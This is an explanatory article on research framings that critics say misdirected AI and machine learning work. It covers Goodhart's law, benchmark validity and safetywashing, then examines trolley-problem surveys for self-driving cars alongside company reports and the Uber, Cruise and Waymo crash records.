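# Problem framings that misdirected AI safety and machine learning research

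## What a problem framing is and how it can mislead research

A problem framing is a way of posing a problem that determines what counts as the question, what counts as an answer and what counts as progress. Researchers usually inherit their framings from earlier influential work, and a framing can go unchecked for years. Critics have accused several well-known framings in machine learning and AI safety (the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) of misdirecting research, though some of these accusations are much stronger than others. The best-known targets are treating self-driving car ethics as a choice of whom to hit; studying image classifiers through tiny changes to their inputs; safety tests that mostly track how capable a model is; safety methods that became product methods; trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely; and early theoretical work on how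 to control very advanced AI.

Ordinary working decisions shape how a problem is framed. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team to describe how a vague goal becomes something a computer can predict. In one of its examples, an employer wants to hire "good", personable sales staff, but personableness is hard to measure, so the employer uses sales figures instead. The project then becomes forecasting sales, and a more accurate forecast counts as progress regardless of what the new employees are like.

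The same example shows how a framing differs from a topic, a method and a benchmark. Hiring is the topic, and fitting a statistical model to old sales records is the method. A fixed file of past applicants, with a rule for scoring the predictions, would be a benchmark. The framing is the decision that "good" means "sells a lot", and a team can change the method or build a better benchmark without changing that decision. A benchmark can itself become a framing when a whole community adopts it. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that this happened with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, when success on it came to be treated as progress in machine vision generally. A research agenda is a programme of work that several people or groups pursue under a shared framing.

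Two groups can also frame the same topic differently. Many philosophers and psychologists have read the instruction "make self-driving cars ethical" as a question about choosing victims, and studied it through trolley cases. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defines these as two-way choices between conflicting interests in which the car knows what each action will do. An answer is then a rule about whom to spare. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, treat the instruction as a question of acceptable risk. A car that moves a little to the left in its lane makes one collision slightly more likely and another slightly less likely, so every ordinary manoeuvre shifts risk from one road user to another. An answer under this framing is a policy for distances and speeds. Some current engineering work also takes this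 approach. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), for example, describes software that plans a car's path by balancing the risks to everyone on the road.

Krügel and Uhl object that the victim-choosing framing sets the probability of a crash to one and leaves only severity to discuss. They also criticise engineers, who tend to minimise the probability of a crash and neglect its severity. People working within either framing cannot see what it omits.

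### Three ways to go wrong

Statisticians have long distinguished two errors, seeing an effect that isn't there and missing one that is. In *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, Mitroff and Featheringham (1974) added a third, the chance of having solved the wrong problem.

Passi and Barocas discuss an American university that asks how to get the best return on its financial aid. The analysis recommends splitting a $20,000 scholarship, which would cover one poor student's full tuition, among four wealthier students who will each enrol for a discount and pay the rest. Over four years, this leaves the university $240,000 ahead. The arithmetic is correct, but a critic whom Passi and Barocas cite objects that the university could have asked for the most diverse student body that reaches a given graduation rate, and would have got a different answer. More data or a better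 model would only have made the answer to the original question more precise.

A problem framing can ask the right question but rely on a poor proxy. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the goal people care about. Police forces and courts care about crime, for example, but data on crime itself are incomplete, so developers of prediction software often use arrests. Arrests partly reflect whom the police choose to stop. Passi and Barocas point out that if the test data contain the same distortion as the training data, the software will score well while predicting crime poorly, and no one could tell from the score.

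**Results that mainly serve another purpose.** A study's question can be sound and its measurements honest, yet most of the benefit can go to a goal other than the one that justified the work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compares AI safety with computer security. Engineers can usually tell a faster computer from a more secure one. If speed and security were as entangled as capability and safety are in AI, somebody could pass off a speed improvement as security research. Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general AI capability as a gain in safety.

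A single research agenda can have more than one of these faults, and they need different remedies. A better measure can fix a poor proxy but not a badly chosen question.

### Proxies under pressure: Goodhart's law

A proxy can also start out sound and become unreliable through use. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Most readers know the idea in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

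The mildest version involves no cheating. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates will on average play less well than their height suggests. The problem is worse when selection is extreme enough to reach cases where the correlation no longer holds, since this can happen with little warning. The work also lists causal and adversarial mechanisms. A causal failure would be trying to play better by wearing taller shoes, and an adversarial one would be candidates lying about their height because they know the rule.

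People often cite Goodhart's law as if every proxy must fail. The mathematics is more forgiving. Write *G* for the goal, *M* for the score and *ξ* for the gap between them, so that *M* = *G* + *ξ*. To model hard optimisation, Majka and El-Mhamdi look only at cases where *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, and then raise *m*. They distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as the score rises |
|---|---|
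| No Goodhart | The score stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The score loses its correlation with the goal, which still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

Suppose *G* and *ξ* are independent and both follow bell curves, with variances of 3 and 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula then gives an average *G* of about three quarters of *m* among cases that score above a very high threshold *m*. In this benign outcome, most of a very high score comes from *G*, even though the score hardly helps to tell better from worse among those top cases.

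If, however, extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are much more common than extreme values of the goal (a "heavy tail"), a very high value of the measure is most likely due to a large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the gap determines whether pushing the measure further is useless for the goal or harmful to it. Majka and El-Mhamdi then showed that it also matters how the gap depends on the goal. In one of their examples, large gaps tend to occur with small values of the goal, and pushing the measure up drives the goal towards zero.

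So "they optimised a proxy" is a weak criticism by itself. A critic also needs some idea of how the gap behaves at the top of the scale, but nobody observes *G* or *ξ* directly outside a mathematical model.

### Benchmarks, general capability and alignment

In machine learning the usual proxy is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let researchers compare AI models and check results quickly, but researchers can also spend a great deal of effort on them that matters to nobody else. Raji and colleagues quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that large numbers of people had tried to build the best classifier for irises or mushrooms, two standard datasets, without any visible effect on botany or mycology.

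Such a test may lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that, in the same review, more than half of the benchmarks had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. A benchmark without evidence of construct validity isn't necessarily bad, but a rising score on it may not, by itself, reveal much about the concept in the benchmark's name.

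Tests with different names may measure much the same thing. Zhu examined 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks of a leaderboard in July 2026. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. A single component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most, accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Ren and colleagues use a component of this kind to score general capability, the broad ability that raises a model's scores on most tests at once.

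"General capability" is a summary of benchmark scores, and it leaves out some of the information in them. In Zhu's best-fitting statistical models, several factors predicted scores on a held-out benchmark a little better than one factor did. An AI model's release date also explained about half of the variation in the leading factor, so "general capability" partly reflects how new a model is.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. It is conceptually distinct from capability, since a very capable system could pursue the wrong thing, but the two are easy to confuse when measuring them. If researchers judge alignment by asking which of two answers people prefer, and people prefer the cleverer answer, a more capable model will look better aligned. Ren and colleagues present this argument and the replies to it. One reply is that intent matters most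 in unusual situations, where a model may still be capable but no longer pursue the intended goal.

### Unproductive compared with what?

Calling an agenda "unproductive" is a claim about what would have happened without it, rather than a description of what it produced.

Suppose a research agenda takes 100 researcher-years and produces real results worth 30 units of value. Whether it was the right choice depends on the best alternative open to the same people at the same time, which the agenda's publication record doesn't show. If that alternative would have produced 50 units, the field lost 20 units by pursuing the agenda. If it would have produced only 20, the agenda was the right choice, and a critic who faults it for producing "only" 30 is using the wrong baseline.

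An agenda can also be well worth starting and still grow far too big. Suppose the first 20 researcher-years produced 20 of the 30 units and the remaining 80 produced 10, while the alternative would have produced a steady half unit per researcher-year. The best plan was to spend 20 researcher-years on the agenda and then switch, which would have produced 20 + 40 = 60 units, compared with 30 for the agenda as it happened and 50 for never starting it.

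Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives a real example of this kind of judgement. The interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, cut back its research on one technique because the technique did not seem "useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". The team said it did not consider the technique useless.

We should also subtract the progress that would have happened without the agenda. If companies would have produced 20 of the 30 units anyway for commercial reasons, the agenda added only 10. Ren and colleagues apply this standard to safety research, which they think should improve safety more than the normal course of development would.

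The comparison is fair only if the alternative was open to the same people at the time, with the skills and funding they had. A project that needed tools nobody had yet built doesn't count.

A sound decision can also yield little or nothing. Suppose one agenda has a one in ten chance of producing 1,000 units of value and otherwise produces nothing, while a safe alternative would produce 50. The first agenda has an expected value of 100, so a sensible funder would choose it, even though it will produce nothing nine times out of ten. Such a failure is a reasonable bet that didn't succeed, whereas a misdirecting framing draws effort away from better uses available at the time.

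One way to test whether a framing was at fault is to imagine that the work had fully succeeded on its own terms. Google DeepMind's team recommends a similar check for any proxy task, which is to ask whether success on it would really persuade the researchers that they had moved closer to their goal. If full success would have left the original goal about as far away as before, the framing was probably at fault. If success would have been very valuable, a critic has to show instead that the odds were visibly poor or that a better option was plainly available.

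People inside an agenda may find this hard to judge. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and colleagues proposed the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve many kinds of problems. When it failed, as Raji and colleagues recount, observers at the time mostly blamed the implementation and did not question the idea of a general, disembodied problem solver. Later critics have the opposite problem, hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once it is known.

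### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Nobody can rerun the history of a field, so the evidence on each suspected case is indirect, and each kind of evidence settles a narrower question than whether the framing was a mistake. Comparisons of rival approaches on the same task come closest to showing what would have happened under a different framing. But they usually test the current versions of the methods, which differ from the options researchers had when they began.

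| Kind of evidence | Where it applies | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments | Trolley cases for self-driving cars | Do people judge differently when the outcomes are uncertain? |
| Company documents and crash records | Trolley cases for self-driving cars | Do developers use this framing, and do such choices arise on real roads? |
| Re-tests | Defences against small changes to images | Did the reported gains survive attacks aimed at those particular defences? |
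| Statistics across many models | Safety benchmarks | Do safety scores move separately from general capability? |
| Histories | Safety methods that became product methods | Who used the results, and for what? |
| Task comparisons | Reverse-engineering of neural networks | Does the approach beat simpler methods at a useful job? |
| Researchers' testimony | Early alignment theory | What did the participants believe, and why did some change course? |
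| Replications and publication counts | Machine learning at large | How often do results fail to hold up, and where does the effort go? |

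## Survey experiments on trolley problems for self-driving cars

The trolley problem began in an argument about abortion. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway trolley, who can stay on one track and kill five workmen or steer onto another and kill one. Foot compared this with cases such as a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Both choices trade one life for five, yet most people accept steering the trolley and reject killing the patient. Foot argued that the driver kills somebody either way, whereas the surgeon chooses between killing one person and letting five die, and the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to help. As LaCroix points out in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), trolleys suited Foot's argument because people have fewer fixed opinions about them than about abortion.

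Judith Jarvis Thomson then found a case that Foot's explanation didn't fit. Pulling a switch to divert the trolley kills one person, while doing nothing only lets five die, so Foot's principle forbids a bystander to pull it. Thomson thought pulling it was permissible, but thought it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although the numbers are the same. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a study in which about 90% of people accepted the switch and about 10% accepted the push. Philosophers compare the two cases to find the feature that makes them differ, and they still disagree about what it is. A verdict on the switch alone therefore explains little.

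Self-driving cars gave trolley cases a second use. *The Tunnel Problem*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, describes Jason Millar's case of that name, in which a child wanders into the road at the mouth of a tunnel. The car can carry on and kill the child, or hit the tunnel wall and kill the person inside the car. The goal is now a verdict on the single case, to settle how the car should be programmed. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, use the term "trolley optimism" for the approach of deciding what is right in a trolley case and then programming cars to do the same in a similar crash. The idea has some initial appeal, because a human driver in a crash has little control over who gets hurt and software might have more.

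### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked the public this kind of question in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). Their series of studies included nearly 2,000 people in total, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. In the basic scenario, pedestrians suddenly appear in front of a self-driving car, which can either stay on course and kill them or swerve and kill its passenger. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, a later paper that uses the same data, describes a version in which the number of pedestrians varies from 1 to 100.

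People tended to agree that everyone would be better off if cars minimised casualties, even at the passenger's expense, but they wanted to ride in cars that would protect them whatever the harm to others. This conflict is the "social dilemma" of the title. Most people also seemed to disapprove of a law requiring casualty-minimising cars. Bonnefon and colleagues worried that such a law could increase deaths if buyers put off switching to self-driving cars and the delay killed more people than the law saved.

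Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, think that the choice of scenarios created this dilemma. The surveys mostly used cases in which saving the larger number looks right. But if pulling the lever would save five strangers and kill your own four children, most people think you may leave it alone. Perhaps, then, a moral car needn't always minimise deaths, which would reduce the conflict with what people would buy. That is a fair criticism of how the surveys used the word "moral", but Furey and Hill offer no purchasing data. Bonnefon and colleagues had only stated intentions about a product that hardly anyone could buy.

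### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan also took part in a much larger project, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). The Moral Machine was a website, launched in June 2016, where visitors considered accidents that a self-driving car could not avoid. For each one, they chose between the outcome if the car stayed on course and the outcome if it swerved. In one example, the brakes fail. Staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

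The scenarios varied nine factors: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or elderly people, women or men, fit or less fit people, high or low social status, lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers, passengers or pedestrians, and staying on course or swerving. Each session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of which the software drew from about 26 million possibilities. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

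To separate the nine preferences they used conjoint analysis, a statistical method for working out how much each attribute contributes to choices between bundles of attributes. For age, the estimate is

ΔPr = P(spared if young) − P(spared if elderly),

averaged over everything else that varied. It came to 0.49. When one group is young and the other elderly, exactly one group survives, so a gap of 0.49 means that the young survive in about 74.5% of choices and the elderly in 25.5%.

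This number doesn't measure how many people hold the preference. If 49% of visitors always saved the young and the other 51% ignored age, the gap would also be 0.49. So the published estimate is compatible with most visitors wanting cars to ignore age.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly, and had only weak preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Nearly half a million visitors filled in a questionnaire about themselves. None of the six characteristics examined, such as gender or income, reversed any of the nine preferences.

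Preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan and Indonesia. People in the "Southern" cluster, mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence, cared less about sparing humans over pets and more about sparing women. People in countries with greater economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters less equally.

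Awad and colleagues said that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices children. They noted that a German ethics commission had proposed in 2017 to prohibit distinctions based on age. They also acknowledged that visitors to their site were self-selected, and that the scenarios assumed complete certainty about who was on the road and who would die. They called this assumption technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable.

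However, in a 2017 paper that Furey and Hill quote, some members of the team had already used the votes of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to build an algorithm that would choose for the car in a dilemma, making the survey a draft specification for the car's behavior.

### Letting people decline the choice

The Moral Machine didn't let respondents say that a car should ignore an attribute such as gender. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested how much this mattered by randomly assigning 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a simpler survey, which asked about one attribute at a time. One version forced a choice between two groups and closely reproduced the Moral Machine's results. The other added a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

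In the forced version, 87.7% of respondents chose to save women over men, while 97.9% of those given the extra option wanted the car to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question in that version except the one about saving more people or fewer. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the added option almost certainly caused the difference.

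Awad and colleagues objected in a published reply that the third option had an unfair advantage, since the other two mentioned killing and it did not. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this with a second study of 843 people, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But a narrow majority (53.1%) now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law, and Awad and colleagues pointed out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

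"Treat them equally" also leaves open what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced it with three concrete rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the groups. Staying on course was the most popular. Their sample had only 102 people, but across the three sets of answers the pattern for age is very different from the one for gender:

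| Third option | Ignore gender | Ignore age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a concrete impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The rejection of gender as a criterion survives every change of wording. On age, the wording decides which side has the majority.

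Awad and colleagues also let visitors set a slider for each attribute after the 13 dilemmas, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness and status, although the dilemmas had suggested a preference for people of higher status. It was not equal treatment for age, lawfulness or the number of lives. The software set the sliders' starting positions using estimates from each person's forced choices, which may have pulled the answers towards the earlier results, although more than 99% of users moved at least one slider.

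A forced choice measures which group people would save if they had to pick by the features on the screen, but not whether they want a car to use those features at all, which programmers need to know first. Bigman and Gray suggest imagining a version that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might reveal racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to decide whom to save by race.

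### Replacing certain deaths with risks

Bigman and Gray kept the fatal crash but changed the answers participants could choose. Krügel and Uhl instead made the crash uncertain. Their participants, from a representative sample in Germany, saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 small steps. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. It was least likely with the car in the middle, and moving the car towards either side increased the danger to the people there. Each participant judged one of 29 situations.

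When the cars on either side each carried one person, participants left the self-driving car in the middle, where a crash was least likely. When one car carried more passengers, they moved the self-driving car closer to the car with fewer, on average, and generally moved it further when the difference was larger. They accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash to make a crash less deadly.

More surprisingly, the results were similar when participants imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, where leaving the middle increased their own risk of dying. Bonnefon and colleagues had found that people wanted cars that always protected their passengers. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may lessen when people face a small risk instead of certain death, just as someone might enter a burning building to rescue a child if they had a decent chance of getting out.

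The participants are unlikely to have misunderstood where the risk was lowest, because when Krügel and Uhl asked 51 of them in a follow-up to put the car where an accident was least likely, they placed it almost exactly in the middle. However, only 1,807 of the original 4,104 people answered both comprehension questions correctly and entered the analysis, so the final sample may no longer represent Germany very well. Krügel and Uhl also had no group that faced certain deaths, so the contrast with Bonnefon and colleagues mixes the effect of risk with differences in country, year and task. This makes it weaker evidence about framing than Bigman and Gray's randomised comparison. The study still shows that people will make moral trade-offs in ordinary driving, which the two-outcome surveys could not have detected.

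### Objections to turning verdicts into instructions

Philosophers have argued about whether trolley cases belong in vehicle ethics. Several objections apply only to using verdicts on these cases as instructions for a car.

Johannes Himmelreich doubts that cars will ever face such choices. A car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to be in a trolley-style dilemma, and one moving fast enough to be in such a dilemma probably won't have enough control to choose its victims. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) makes a related argument from the physics of tyres and braking, and concludes that braking in a straight line is always least risky. Keeling replies that a case can be informative even if it never occurs. No real gas is an ideal gas, but the ideal gas law still helps to predict how real gases behave. Similarly, an imaginary crash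 can help to show which features of an action matter morally. This reply justifies using trolley cases in moral theory, but it gives engineers no reason to program a response to them.

Himmelreich also objects that trolley verdicts suit machines with explicit rules, whereas engineers rely heavily on neural networks that learn from examples. Keeling largely concedes this. Some philosophers have designed "collision optimisation algorithms", which take a trolley-style crash as input and return the permitted actions. Keeling considers the objection decisive against these, partly because they also require information that a car wouldn't have, such as each person's exact chance of survival. Keeling still defends using trolley cases to work out what makes an action right. Engineers and philosophers can then design the car with that in mind, without expecting the car to reason about it in a crash.

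Basl and Behrends show that accepting the principle a trolley case supports doesn't always mean programming a car to follow the verdict in that case. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible but disagree about whether to train the car on unavoidable crashes. Suppose this training would save 5 lives a year in those crashes but lead to 50 more deaths by making everyday driving slightly worse. To save the most lives, the programmers should then leave the training out, even if the car sometimes hits five people when it could have hit one.

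Jaques makes a different objection in *Why the moral machine is a monster*: "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Saving a child instead of an elderly person may seem reasonable in one crash, but if every car did so, elderly people could no longer safely cross a supermarket car park where children were running about. Likewise, a rule that sacrifices jaywalkers amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking. Jaques concludes that the trolley problem is the wrong tool, but the argument seems to count only against turning verdicts about single cases into general rules. Basl and Behrends also insist that designers must consider the whole range of situations, yet they still use trolley cases to test principles.

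### Objections to polling people about dilemmas

LaCroix argues that when researchers score an algorithm by its agreement with the Moral Machine's data, they use survey answers as a proxy for moral facts and present a measure of agreement with average opinion as a measure of ethics. One could reply that there are no moral facts, in which case public acceptance is the best available standard. LaCroix accepts that this would make the data suitable for measuring acceptance, but says that many researchers describe their target as ethical behaviour. Awad and colleagues' original survey mostly claimed to describe preferences, so the objection doesn't apply to it, but it does apply to the voting algorithm that some of them built.

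Jaques adds that the design encourages prejudice. If a screen shows a fit man and a large woman with no other difference, people will choose based on fitness or gender. Bigman and Gray's results largely support this, at least for gender, fitness and status. Jaques also expects that anyone who thinks about general rules will reject age as a criterion, but the evidence supports this less well. When Paulo and colleagues asked explicitly how to program cars, most participants still chose to save the child.

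Himmelreich would rather ask what compromise most people could accept, because society needs one when people disagree about morality. A trolley case concerns only an individual's choice. Keeling agrees that broad acceptance is necessary but not that it is sufficient, because a majority might accept an immoral rule. Both positions count against using a poll of trolley verdicts as the final answer, Himmelreich's because the poll collects the wrong kind of judgement and Keeling's because preferences alone could not settle the matter.

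### Objections to the thought experiment itself

Fewer arguments threaten trolley cases as Foot used them. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes, so lessons from trolley cases may not carry over to roads. Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk. A car that doesn't know which of several possible situations *ω* it is in should choose the action with the highest expected value,

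Σ *cr*(*ω*ᵢ) × *u*(*x*ᵢ),

where *cr*(*ω*ᵢ) is how likely the car takes each situation to be and *u*(*x*ᵢ) is the moral value of what the action would lead to there. Trolley cases help to determine *u*. Risk adds the probabilities, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a better or worse outcome. Basl and Behrends add that a thought experiment can include uncertainty anyway, for example a switch that works 80% of the time.

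Keeling's answer succeeds if an outcome has the same value whether it is certain or merely possible, which is a substantial assumption. Exposing someone to a danger may be unfair even if no accident follows, and a theory that only adds up the value of outcomes has to account for that unfairness. It helps that Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include how they came about, but trolley cases with certain outcomes can't show how much weight the unfairness of a risk should have.

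In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2019), Julian De Freitas and colleagues call trolley dilemmas too contrived to be of practical use. They say that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm and that trolley cases won't make cars better at it. Keeling agrees that the cases won't help with the engineering, but uses them to argue that harm isn't all that matters. In his example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A self-driving car could accelerate into the motorcyclist and save the crowd, but most people would probably allow it to brake instead, even though more people would die. This is a good argument against the view that only the amount of harm counts, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim De Freitas and colleagues made, that avoiding harm is the *main* goal.

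LaCroix goes further than most critics and says that moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answers, but Foot and Thomson did not treat them that way. They started from the judgements that steering the trolley is permissible and that killing the patient or pushing the man is not, then looked for a principle that explains both. Their method depends on judgements that can change, and by 2008 Thomson no longer believed that the bystander may pull the switch.

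## Company documents and crash records compared with the trolley framing

The surveys couldn't show whether companies were designing cars around trolley cases, or whether such cases ever occurred on real roads. Company documents give some evidence on the first question, and crash records give some on the second.

### What scholars and companies wrote

Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, compared academic papers with company documents. They searched two databases for academic papers that combined terms such as "driverless" with "ethics" or "moral", and kept 238, of which 195 were theoretical and 43 empirical. More than half referred to the trolley problem.

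The review of company documents began with the 66 firms that had a California permit to test self-driving cars in June 2020. The researchers found 86 usable business and technical reports from 29 of these firms, including Waymo, Tesla, Toyota and Uber. They read the reports against a list of 21 ethical issues and checked their reading with a keyword search. More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue. None addressed fairness, and none described a car that has to choose between victims.

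A few companies came close to describing a trolley problem. Nuro wrote that its unoccupied delivery vehicle could put the safety of people ahead of its cargo in an unavoidable collision. Other companies wrote about "edge cases", rare and dangerous situations that they test in simulation. Martinho and colleagues take these passages as a sign of underlying concern about dilemmas. That reading seems generous, because Nvidia gave examples such as emergency vehicles, pedestrians and animals, and a car can meet any of those without having to choose whom to harm.

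The companies said much more about blame. Toyota accepted that no system will prevent every crash, but hoped to build a car that is never responsible for one. Intel promised that its cars would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the person was running "super-humanly fast". Martinho and colleagues conclude that the industry was designing to minimize its risk of liability.

Liability also gives companies that have thought hard about dilemmas a reason not to publish their conclusions. Martinho and colleagues describe a legal argument that a manufacturer who programs a car to swerve towards the smaller group has deliberately targeted those people, and could owe punitive damages. The manufacturer might owe less if the car stayed on course, even if more people died.

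A topic's absence from these reports is weak evidence that engineers didn't discuss it. Martinho and colleagues say that companies curate such documents for investors, customers and regulators, and they recommend that researchers spend time inside the companies instead. Their sample also left out blog posts and web pages, and it had no documents from 37 of the 66 permit holders.

The figure for scholars also needs careful reading, because an article that mentions the trolley problem to dismiss it counts as much as one devoted to it. Several scholars in the sample did complain that the problem was getting too much attention. The search terms selected papers about ethics, so a paper on detecting cyclists at night would rarely have turned up. "More than half" therefore describes writing about the ethics of self-driving cars and is weak evidence of how much effort went into making the cars safe.

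### The Uber death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

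| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, soon predicted to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Returned to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
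| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around, and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, and with it the evidence that she was crossing the road. The car hit her at 39 mph.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to step in during the delay, but the system didn't warn her that the delay had begun. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency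 to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

No choice between victims arose. The NTSB's timeline contains one pedestrian and nobody else whom hard braking would have endangered.

One detail does relate to the trolley framing. If maximum braking couldn't prevent a crash, Uber's system would only slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe. Krügel and Uhl criticise engineers for neglecting severity, and this is a very literal case. With 1.2 seconds left the car was about 22 metres away, so constant braking at the system's own limit of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph, ignoring the time that brakes take to build up force. Trolley cases start when a crash has become unavoidable, so an engineer who took them seriously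 might at least have asked what the car did at that moment. But nobody needed a theory of whom to spare to work out that the car should brake hard. Uber later changed the rule, and also changed the software so that it kept its record of an object's movements.

### The Cruise dragging in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car ran over the woman and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

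The woman survived. Cruise explained that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Carrier Management (2024) reported that engineers at the consultancy Exponent found the car had also lost track of where the woman was and misjudged its own position. Together, these errors made it drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

This incident started more like a trolley case than the others did, with a person suddenly in front of a car that, according to Cruise, could not avoid her. But none of the accounts includes a second person whom the car could have hit instead. The car also dragged her after the collision, whereas a trolley case ends at the collision.

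The company's conduct after the crash was also a failure. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated on behalf of Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a Californian regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. Staff planned to play the full video and let officials ask about it. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's leaders were focused on correcting news reports that their car had caused the accident. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later, and Cruise eventually admitted to giving federal regulators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

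The preoccupation with fault fits what Martinho and colleagues had found in the industry's reports. Cruise correctly said that another driver caused the first collision, but this did not address the part of the accident that its own car caused.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, has driven far enough to give some idea of how often dilemmas occur, which two bad crashes can't show. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The 95% reduction works out to about 3 serious crashes instead of 58.

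Waymo's own analysts made these calculations. They left out freeways and adjusted the human crash rates for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They acknowledge that no perfect comparison exists, partly because people fail to report many of their crashes.

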